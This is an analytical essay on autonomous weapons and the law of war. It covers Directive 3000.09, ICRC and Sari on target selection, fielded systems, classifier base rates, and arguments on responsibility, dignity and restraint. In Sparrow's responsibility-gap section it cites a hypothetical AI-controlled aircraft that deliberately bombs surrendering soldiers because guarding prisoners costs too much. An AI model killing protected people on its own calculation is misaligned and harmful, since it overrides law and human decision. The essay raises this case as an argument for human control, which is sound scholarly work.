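The US directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, draws a similar line between semi-autonomous weapons, whose target or group of targets is selected by an operator, and autonomous weapons, which select their own. The directive also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which still choose their own targets but give the operator a veto. The veto is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it.

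The current public version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones. The directive also covers autonomous functions in armed vehicles and aircraft that people operate remotely or from on board, so having a human pilot does not exempt a weapon from the policy.

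The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The president issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to a notice by the American privacy organisation EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which made the deadline 3 September. There seems to have been no public report of an updated directive by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it.

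The least clear term in the 2023 text is "specific target group". Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander knew which formation to attack, but can no longer know which tank a drone will hit, or when and where. The swarm may therefore have changed from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during its flight, without any change to its software.

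The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague on purpose. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

### Sari's account of target selection

Sari argues that target selection is never fully automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon, because people always make some of the choices. He thinks diplomats should spend less effort on questions about the verbs in their definition, such as whether "identify" is separate from "select", and more on which tasks people do before activation and which they leave to the machine.

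In principle, a machine could run the entire process, from discovering a possible target to deciding that it is lawful. Sari considers this unrealistic for a weapon in the field, because even military headquarters, which have much more computing power and information, cannot do it. A guided missile, by contrast, selects nothing if it only has to reach a target that somebody has already chosen. The weapons that matter for the law lie between these extremes. A person chooses a class of targets, and the machine searches for members of that class.

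Sari applies this to the precautions rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify its target as far as is feasible. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Before launch, a commander can decide that rocket launchers are military objectives, but cannot know whether the object a sensor detects an hour later will be a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification when the weapon is activated, and that the machine does part of it. He reasons in the same way about proportionality, because nobody can estimate the harm to civilians near a target before knowing which target it is.

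Sari presents this as a disagreement with the ICRC, which holds that users must ensure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. The ICRC accepts that users can do this only if strict limits apply to the weapon and its surroundings. Both accept that the user has not seen the target. The ICRC treats this as a reason to restrict the weapon until a person can answer for everything it might hit, while Sari counts the machine's match as part of the verification. Sari's reading describes existing weapons better, but the law places the duty on people, so a commander who relies on the machine's match would still need good grounds for trusting it.

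Sari and the ICRC also disagree about mines. He excludes them because a mine normally reacts to whoever or whatever sets it off, without searching for targets or choosing between them. This isn't entirely convincing, because a mine that detonates only between two weight limits does apply a simple criterion. The person who laid it also knows no more about when it will go off, or who will be there, than the user of a searching drone knows about its target.

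### Four cases

The table below applies the ICRC's test to four arrangements. Only the ship's gun and the searching munition are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.

| Case | What people chose | What the machine chose | What the user knows after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship | When to turn on automatic fire, and what counts as a threat | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | Roughly where, but not which object or when |
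| A remotely flown drone with terminal guidance | The particular target | How to steer over the last few hundred metres | Which target, roughly where, and when to within seconds |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars | The types of radar, the search area and the launch time | Which radar to hit, and when | Only the area and the period |
| A list of targets that software proposes and an officer approves | Which proposals to accept, and when and how to attack | Which candidates to put on the list, and perhaps their order | Which target, when and where |

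Phalanx entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, without input from an operator. It is an operator-supervised weapon in the American scheme. The British government took a different view in 2018, telling the UN expert group that systems such as Phalanx can detect targets that fit parameters set by a person, but do not select targets by their own reasoning. This disagreement arises partly because Phalanx has so little to choose. The crew would want it to shoot at every missile heading for the ship, so it makes little difference which one it shoots at first. The serious danger is that a friendly aircraft or an airliner will match the parameters.

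With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the machine takes over near the end of the flight. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. The drone can then continue its attack if it loses its radio link to the pilot. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also do this, although an operator flew the weapon until its final dive. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. A civilian could walk up to the target in that time, and a pilot without a radio link could not call off the attack.

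A small change to its software could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon. If the drone loses sight of the truck its pilot selected, the software may let it crash or continue to the truck's last known position, and the pilot's choice still stands. But if the software is changed to look for another truck, the machine is choosing the target, though someone watching from the ground might not notice any difference.

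The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, is designed to search for its targets. It flies to an area, circles, compares any radar signal it detects with a library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off the attack. According to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals with much the same kind of sensor, but when a crew fires it at a particular radar that they have already identified, the crew has chosen the target.

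Harpy's matching problem is fairly simple, because the signal it homes in on is also what makes the radar a military target. Matching by appearance is riskier. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognises targets from features its software has learned. The pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Rafael, the manufacturer, has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines a weapon of this kind searching an area for both air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranking the targets it finds and dividing its attacks among them. The learned features are only a proxy for the facts that make something a lawful target, so the quality of the machine's choice would depend on how closely the features correspond to those facts.

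The Red Cross test doesn't cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares telephone, image and location data, for example to check that a suspicious phone number is at a particular address, and suggests targets to analysts. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. An officer who approves one of these proposals knows which target the force will strike, when and where. The software therefore isn't an autonomous weapon under the test, and it may not be part of a weapon at all.

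Yet the software may rule out most of the possible targets. Suppose it examines 10,000 buildings and proposes 100, and an officer rejects 10 of these. The software has ruled out 9,900 buildings and the officer 10. The test identifies who made the last choice, but that may not be who influenced it most. The value of the officer's approval depends on how carefully the officer checks the proposals, and no definition of an autonomous weapon can guarantee careful checking.

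### Evidence of attacks without human selection

Machines do pick the target in some attacks. The ICRC stated in 2026 that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines, which explode without anyone selecting the victim, were in use long before the debate about robots began.

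The public evidence is much weaker for the weapon campaigners fear most, a mobile one that finds and kills people without anyone choosing them. Most discussions of it begin with a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. The panel said the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, disputes that it acted autonomously and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

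Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone performed the whole targeting process on board. But that standard is very demanding, since the Kargu-2 would have counted as an autonomous weapon if it had just picked out a vehicle that matched a profile. The important question is whether an operator had already chosen the vehicles or people it attacked, which can't be determined from the panel's description of a capability.

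More recent reports have similar gaps. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets, even where jamming prevents radio control. If this is accurate, the V2U meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. But the description comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and it covers what the weapon can do, not how it chose its target in any particular attack.

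Just Security also reports that in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, operators manually selected the final groups of targets on their screens. It also reports that the drones could identify and rank targets, and continue if they lost the radio signal. If so, people chose the groups, and the software may have chosen particular aircraft within them. This would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

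The figures on harm from drones also don't show whether machines chose the targets. Mother Jones cites a UN report which found that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and that some of the drones were semi-autonomous. This is strong evidence that drones are harming civilians, but an operator still selects the target or group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon.

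American practice is also partly hidden. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise the use of fully autonomous offensive weapons, and found no reports to the contrary. But the Pentagon has not directly denied using them, and it is reportedly developing weapons that could become fully autonomous, including armed jet skis.

Outsiders have trouble proving what happened because the same weapon can work in several ways. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American company, could carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Investigators may be able to tell from wreckage or a video of a strike what sensors a drone carried, but they could rarely tell which of these arrangements its users had chosen. For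 that they would need the software settings, the mission records and the operator's orders, which armed forces seldom publish. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

### The objection that these weapons are old

Some lawyers think the alarm about autonomous weapons comes decades late. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that these weapons were already in use, and she and others have pointed out that governments had used them for decades without much protest. This history makes it harder to argue that a machine should never select a target. The Phalanx ship-defence system has selected targets since 1980, and few people want to leave sailors unprotected against missiles that arrive too quickly for a human to respond.

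The record is less reassuring about future weapons, because most autonomous weapons in service have aimed at objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and have worked in places with few or no civilians. People have tolerated guns that fire at missiles over the sea for decades, but we can infer little from this about how they would react to a drone that searches a town for fighters. They may also not have protested because they rarely learn how a weapon chose its target.

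Anti-personnel mines, which act without a human selecting the target, provoked a great deal of protest. Their effects on civilians led many states first to restrict them and then to agree on a complete ban. The ICRC maintains that mines are autonomous weapons, and if so, the claim that autonomous weapons caused little protest is false. Sari maintains that they are not, in which case the claim holds, but only for a group of weapons that were rarely aimed at people.

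Harpy is a better example for Crootof's side. It is an offensive weapon that searches for hours, far from its operators, and it has been in service for over thirty years. A supporter of limits can reply that an enemy radar can be identified by its signal, whereas a person or a truck cannot. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a machine may sometimes choose its target, depending on what it is choosing among and where. A treaty that banned all target selection by machines would prohibit Phalanx and Harpy as well as the drone over the town. To treat these weapons differently, its drafters would need rules about the kinds of target, the place and the supervision.

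## Reasons for human control that rest on law and responsibility

A drone hunting fighters in a town raises harder legal questions than a gun shooting down missiles over the sea, because an attacker must judge much more about people than about missiles. Supporters of human control argue that only a person can make these judgements properly, and that a person must answer for an attack that breaks the law.

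In its position paper, revised in March 2026, the ICRC concludes that software may carry out technical tasks but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, because the law places the duties of an attacker on people. The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the user must make this judgement at activation.

### Judgements that a target profile cannot hold

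Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters, but they may attack a civilian only while that civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Whether a civilian is doing so can depend on their intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing to help the other side, but the law still protects him if he is stealing for personal gain, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

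A fighter who surrenders or is disabled by a wound can also gain legal protection within seconds. The law does not prescribe a single gesture for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like a soldier about to raise one. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

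Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made the same argument about civilians. In one example, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand her fear and hold fire, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two people with weapons.

The legal protection of some objects can also change. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a hotel becomes one only while it houses troops, and a civilian lorry only while an army is using it. A target profile can describe the lorry's shape, but the shape doesn't show who is using it.

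Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and both can change after a commander activates a weapon. Suppose a commander checks that some farms are empty, then activates a munition to search them for rocket launchers. Forty minutes later, a bus full of evacuees stops beside a launcher. The launcher still matches the target profile and is still a military objective, but attacking it may now be disproportionate. The commander must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital if the strike cuts off its electricity.

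The military advantage of a strike depends on the course of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who defend the legality of autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop*, point out that destroying a command post is worth more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. The comparison is even harder when a weapon makes several strikes. According to the ICRC, a commander who sends munitions against several radars to break up one air-defence system may judge each strike in light of the whole operation. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander must justify each one separately.

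The legal duty to take precautions continues after a weapon is activated, and it includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that neither advance instructions nor a self-deactivation mechanism is enough by itself to meet this duty. If another feasible weapon would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene, the attacker may have to use that weapon instead.

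### Why 95 per cent accuracy can be far too low

Even a program that recognised legal status fairly well would make many mistakes where lawful targets are rare. For example, part of a town might hold 1,000 people, of whom 20 are lawful targets. The program might correctly classify 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 95 per cent of everyone else.

The classifier flags 19 of the 20 lawful targets and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 people, or 5 per cent. Only 28 per cent of the 68 people it flags are therefore lawful targets. A weapon that attacked everyone it flagged would hit more than two protected people for each lawful target.

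The general formula uses three proportions: *b*, the share of people who are lawful targets; *s*, the share of lawful targets that the classifier flags; and *f*, the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are lawful targets is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.02, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. If the manufacturer had tested the classifier on 500 lawful targets and 500 protected people, 95 per cent of its flags would have been correct. That result would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a commander who expected the same proportion in the town. For 99 per cent of its flags in the town to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one protected person in 5,000.

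A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to 88 per cent if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. But a second check using the same camera and software would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Surrender lowers the share of flagged people who are lawful targets. If five of the 20 fighters surrender after activation and the classifier cannot detect this, it will still flag about 68 people, but only about 14 of them (21 per cent) will be lawful targets.

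The result is very different for tanks in a remote desert. Suppose 80 of 100 vehicles there are enemy tanks and the others are civilian lorries. A classifier with the same accuracy flags 76 tanks and one lorry, so 99 per cent of its flags are correct. A real classifier might also make fewer errors, because a tank's shape and heat are distinctive and closely tied to its military character. An incoming missile is even easier to identify in most places, because few civilian objects move like one. The town example is a strong argument against letting this classifier choose people to attack there, but not against Phalanx.

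### The reply that existing law is enough

Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. They compare autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate for lawful use against military targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. They argue that an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers likewise has lawful uses where no civilians are present. They accept that such a weapon would need limits on where it could go, and perhaps on how long it could operate. They also accept that a weapon meant for attacking people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

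The ICRC agrees with much of this, since it also wants autonomous weapons kept away from civilians. The two sides disagree more about what machines may do in populated areas. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the law may not demand more of a machine than of a weapon under human control. Pilots already attack aircraft they cannot see, and human judgement has caused disasters. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

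For proportionality, they suggest people could set a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target before launch. They think accepting one expected civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in an intense war. The weapon could estimate the likely harm with methods like those armed forces already use, and hold fire if the estimate exceeded the limit. Because the value of a tank varies, they say the limit would have to be either very low or adjustable. But a commander could adjust it during the attack only if the radio link was working, and one of the main reasons to use an autonomous weapon is that it can fight without a link.

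Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose simpler restrictions for early weapons. A weapon might have to hold fire, or request an operator's decision, whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target. This would avoid the need to weigh a life against a tank, but it would work only if the weapon could detect people inside buildings and vehicles. Anderson and Waxman also warn that someone will probably build a weapon that fires at whoever is shooting, without regard for civilians, which would be easier to make than a lawful weapon. They would still rather adapt existing law than ban autonomous weapons, and argue in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* that it would be wrong to give up a chance to reduce the harm of war. Several governments, including Russia, have also argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient.

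In *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Groves (2015) cites the British Brimstone missile as a machine that already satisfies the rule of distinction. Brimstone can use radar in flight to search for targets. According to Groves, it strikes only armoured vehicles that match a programmed signature and ignores cars and buses.

This is useful evidence that a machine can tell a tank from a bus, but much weaker evidence about people. The signature does not show whether a tank's crew has climbed out to surrender or whether a family is sheltering beside it. Whoever fires the missile must deal with those possibilities by choosing a suitable place and time. Groves also argues that opponents must show that every use of autonomous weapons would be unlawful. That would be necessary to prove that the weapons are already illegal, but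 not to justify a new treaty. Many states banned anti-personnel mines without first proving that every use would be unlawful.

### Arkin's claim that machines could obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research had US Army funding, thinks the comparison with human soldiers favours machines in the long run. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, blames war crimes on causes such as revenge, poor training, unclear orders and pleasure in the power to kill. He gives six reasons why robots might do better:

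- A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain of its target.
- It may have better sensors than a person.
- It feels no fear or anger.
- It need not distort new information to fit what it already expects, a human tendency that may have contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster.
- It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster.
- It can watch the soldiers around it and report violations.

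Only some of the arguments for military robots are reasons to let a robot choose its targets. A person operating a robot from a distance can also wait safely before firing and use the same sensors. A robot could report war crimes without carrying a weapon. The case for autonomy therefore depends mainly on the robot's speed, its lack of emotion and its freedom from certain human biases. A fair test would compare the autonomous weapon with a person who had the same sensors and software, since an army could choose that arrangement.

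Arkin calls his laboratory's work, a prototype tested in simulation, "baby-steps", and does not claim to have built such a robot. He acknowledges that engineers have yet to work out how a robot could recognize lawful targets in the field, or fighters who are protected because they have surrendered or are wounded, and he expects success only in narrow situations. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* sets out his condition for accepting the weapons, which is that they avoid civilian casualties better than soldiers do. If they did, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use them.

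### The responsibility gap

Even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, some of their attacks would still kill people unlawfully. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who could fairly take the blame. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has four steps:

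1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the people who designed or made the weapon, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. None of them can fairly take responsibility for what a truly autonomous machine chooses to do.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends the first step by arguing that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If nobody was responsible, the courts would have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that any war will include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

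If a robot kills someone because it was programmed carelessly, the programmer is to blame. But the more a machine learns from experience, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

A manufacturer that hides a defect is also at fault. But Sparrow thinks that if the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong target, responsibility shifts to those who used it anyway. Victims might still sue the manufacturer, but winning damages would not prove that anyone committed a crime.

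The commander is the most plausible person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks the same reasoning covers existing autonomous weapons. But he thinks it is unfair to blame an officer for the choices of a machine that really makes its own decisions.

Sparrow argues that punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that deserved our sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would still mean losing a person. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this objection, but nobody has a practical way of holding today's weapons responsible.

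Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear full responsibility. International law makes it a crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in hostilities, so a court can convict an adult of either without deciding who was to blame for each killing. The comparison suggests that states could likewise make it a crime to deploy certain autonomous weapons.

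Sparrow accepted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push armies towards dropping the requirement. He thought a version of the problem also arises when a pilot makes the final decision but relies on software to identify the target.

### Intent and knowledge in criminal law

Criminal law creates a narrower gap in responsibility that doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a conviction for a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. For the crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors must show that the accused intentionally directed the attack against them. For a disproportionate attack,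 they must show that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

One officer programs a weapon to hunt civilians and is plainly guilty if it kills them. A second sends the 95 per cent classifier into the town after reading that most of the people it flags will be legally protected from attack. This officer may claim to have aimed only at fighters, but could hardly deny knowing what would happen. A third uses a well-tested weapon that has almost never made a mistake, and it kills a group of surrendering soldiers. This officer neither intended the deaths nor knew they would happen, so a conviction is unlikely.

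Some courts have required less than certain knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for criminal liability for some unlawful attacks on civilians. Under that standard, an officer who ignored a serious warning about a weapon might be liable, but the third officer still would not be.

The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. It does not easily fill the responsibility gap either, because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander who launches an unlawful attack can still be directly guilty, but prosecutors must prove that commander's own intent and knowledge.

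A state can owe compensation for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. The United States, for instance, paid compensation to the families of those killed in the *Vincennes* disaster, although no court convicted anyone. People made the decision in that case, so human control does not guarantee a conviction.

### Replies to Sparrow

Arkin and others reject Sparrow's third step. Arkin argues that these machines have no moral agency, so responsibility for their actions works as it does for other weapons. It could fall on scientists, industrialists and policymakers as well as commanders and soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise hold the people who launch or program the weapon fully responsible for complying with the proportionality rule. An operator who approved a weapon that was not precise enough for use in a city would break the rule if excessive civilian harm was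 reasonably likely.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke draws on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Several people likewise narrow an autonomous weapon's choice of target, so the engineer could answer for the target profile, the reviewer for approving the weapon, and the commander for where and when it is used. But a wrongful death might result from several small errors, none serious enough to be a crime.

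In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. This would make the blame less unfair to that person, who could have declined the post. It would also give victims' relatives someone to hold responsible. But a criminal court is supposed to punish people for their own guilt, which an advance agreement does not establish.

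These replies largely succeed for weapons such as Harpy and Brimstone, which follow fixed criteria, and Sparrow did not object to existing weapons on this ground. His argument applies better to machines whose actions users cannot predict. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful by nature if users cannot understand, predict or explain its effects. If the ICRC is right, existing law already forbids some of the machines that worried Sparrow.

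### What would change if machines improved

The argument from error would weaken the most. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one protected person in 5,000 would largely overcome the base-rate problem in the town. If it also recognised surrender and wounds as well as a soldier does, it could handle the ICRC's hardest examples. But good test results would not be enough. The ICRC warns that hacking, false signals and deliberate deception make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries. But a trick that fools one machine will probably fool others with the same software, while another soldier may see through a disguise that fooled the first.

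Technical improvements would help with only part of the proportionality judgement. Better sensors could give a more accurate estimate of how many civilians an attack on a bridge would kill, but a person would still have to decide how many deaths destroying the bridge would justify, though perhaps before the weapon was launched.

If an autonomous weapon reliably harmed fewer civilians than any feasible alternative, the duty to minimise harm under the rule on precautions would favour using it. Arkin compares this argument with Human Rights Watch's position that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

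The ICRC reads the law as requiring a person to determine whether an attack is lawful, however good the machine is. But a commander with strong evidence that a weapon is reliable could make that judgement more confidently for a whole area and period, and would have less legal reason to examine each target. Anyone who still wanted a person to consider every target would need reasons that don't depend on the machine's error rate, such as dignity or mercy.

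Better autonomous weapons would probably cause fewer wrongful deaths, but it would be harder to hold anyone criminally responsible for the ones that still occurred. The more reliable a weapon had been, the harder it would be to prove that its commander knew it would kill the wrong people.

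## Reasons for human control that would hold even if machines erred less

Suppose an army has a weapon that carries out fewer unlawful strikes than its soldiers do, and careful tests in real fighting have confirmed this. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object, because they care about who makes the decision to kill as well as how often it is wrong.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them. Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warns that people who argue only about the empirical question are left waiting to see whether some clever programmer meets that standard.

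### Dignity, and the reply about artillery shells

Asaro argues that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life "in each and every use of force". The person who decides must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and relevant information, and must be accountable for the result. An untrained person who presses a button for each target on a screen would not meet these conditions.

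Asaro supports this principle by comparing killing in war with justice in court. He describes due process as essentially a right to question whether a rule fits your case and to appeal to another person's understanding, so he thinks an automated judge would be unacceptable however well it performed. The comparison is weak on a battlefield because an enemy fighter, unlike a defendant, gets no hearing before a soldier shoots and has no legal right to one. But Asaro also argues that the law of war gives attackers a duty to think about the lives they may take. A machine could reach the same answer as a thoughtful soldier without anyone having carried out that duty.

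Christof Heyns, a law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, observed in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that most legal and moral codes assume that people make the decision to take a life. "Taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop," he wrote. In a later article, quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), he wrote that someone facing a machine cannot make even a futile appeal to the enemy's humanity and becomes merely an object to destroy.

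Whether the dignity argument rules out autonomous weapons depends on how much the human decision has to cover. Critics usually object that a soldier in a trench cannot appeal to an artillery shell either. A defender of the argument can answer that the shell is only a tool, and that a gunner decided to fire it. But a commander also decided to launch the autonomous weapon. If it is enough for someone to decide to use force, both weapons may be acceptable. If someone must consider each person who may die, both are unacceptable, as is most aerial bombing.

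Asaro draws the line between these two positions. He requires a person to deliberately choose a specific target, which an artillery crew does when it chooses a place and a time. The rule is coherent, but it is hard to see how a soldier in a trench is treated with more dignity because a person, rather than a machine, chose the coordinates.

In a better version of the dignity argument, the objection is to sorting people. An autonomous weapon that hunts people compares each person it detects with its target profile and kills those who match. The objection doesn't apply to artillery, because a shell doesn't classify anyone. It might apply to a sniper ordered to shoot anyone carrying a rifle, since the sniper also matches people to a description. But the sniper may notice something the description left out and decide not to shoot.

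An absolute rule requiring human decisions could also lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers would unlawfully kill 50 civilians in a campaign and the weapon would kill 20, the rule would result in 30 more deaths. It would mostly benefit enemy fighters, whom the army may lawfully kill, by ensuring that a human made the decision to kill them. Asaro's principle would not let a machine make that decision even to spare those 30 civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky also base their case on dignity, but they accept that a dramatic enough reduction in harm could outweigh it.

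### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that even a robot whose decisions were as good as a human soldier's or better would still lack something, because it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare it with a racist who joins an army fighting a just war so that he can kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. Most people would think it wrong to send him, even if he shot only lawful targets.

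Much of this unease probably comes from fear of what the racist will do when nobody is watching. Even if we were certain he would never break the law, we would still object to his hatred, but a machine has no hatred. A closer comparison would be a soldier who feels nothing about killing and follows the rules out of habit. Many people would find him disturbing, though it is less clear that his lawful shots wrong the people he hits.

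Robillard (2018) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that a machine's "decisions" result from decisions people made earlier, when they designed and programmed it. He rejects the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. On this account, the relevant reasons are human ones, and we can ask whether they were good.

This reply works better for some attacks than for others, because earlier human decisions can supply reasons for a killing if the possible targets are few and much alike. Suppose a commander sends weapons against an armoured column advancing on a town. The commander's reason, to stop the advance, applies to every vehicle in the column. If the commander instead sends a weapon to search a district for enemy soldiers all day, it may find a conscript who is walking away from the front. He may still be a lawful target, but the commander's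 reason for the attack hardly applies to him, and nobody has considered whether there is another reason to kill him.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that the central moral question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could pass this test. They also conclude that the public has a responsibility to regulate how manufacturers design and make the weapons. If they are right, a weapon that made few enough errors and did not shift danger unfairly onto civilians would need no further human decision at the moment of the strike.

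### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, object to autonomous weapons even assuming that the weapons can follow the law of war at least as well as people can. They object because the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never requires it. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can decide not to, perhaps out of compassion or on a whim. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its conditions, so nobody can make that choice.

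The main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but also said that he had come to shoot fascists and that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected five such stories, and in each the soldier could lawfully have fired.

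A commander who had sent an autonomous weapon over the trench 40 minutes earlier could not have spared the man, because nobody can feel pity over a detail that has not yet appeared, and no engineer would have thought to program an exception for trousers. An artillery crew that cannot see where its shells land could not have spared him either, whereas a pilot flying an armed drone by video may see the target very well. The argument is therefore stronger against a weapon that searches for hours than against one that strikes seconds after a person has looked.

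Shany and Shereshevsky think two things are lost when a person no longer chooses whether to fire. One is restraint, since soldiers and commanders do not normally attack everything they lawfully could, while machines might use force to the full extent the law allows. The other is a part of human dignity, which they tie to the belief that people still shape what happens to them, because the attacker can refuse to fire and the target can hope to be spared.

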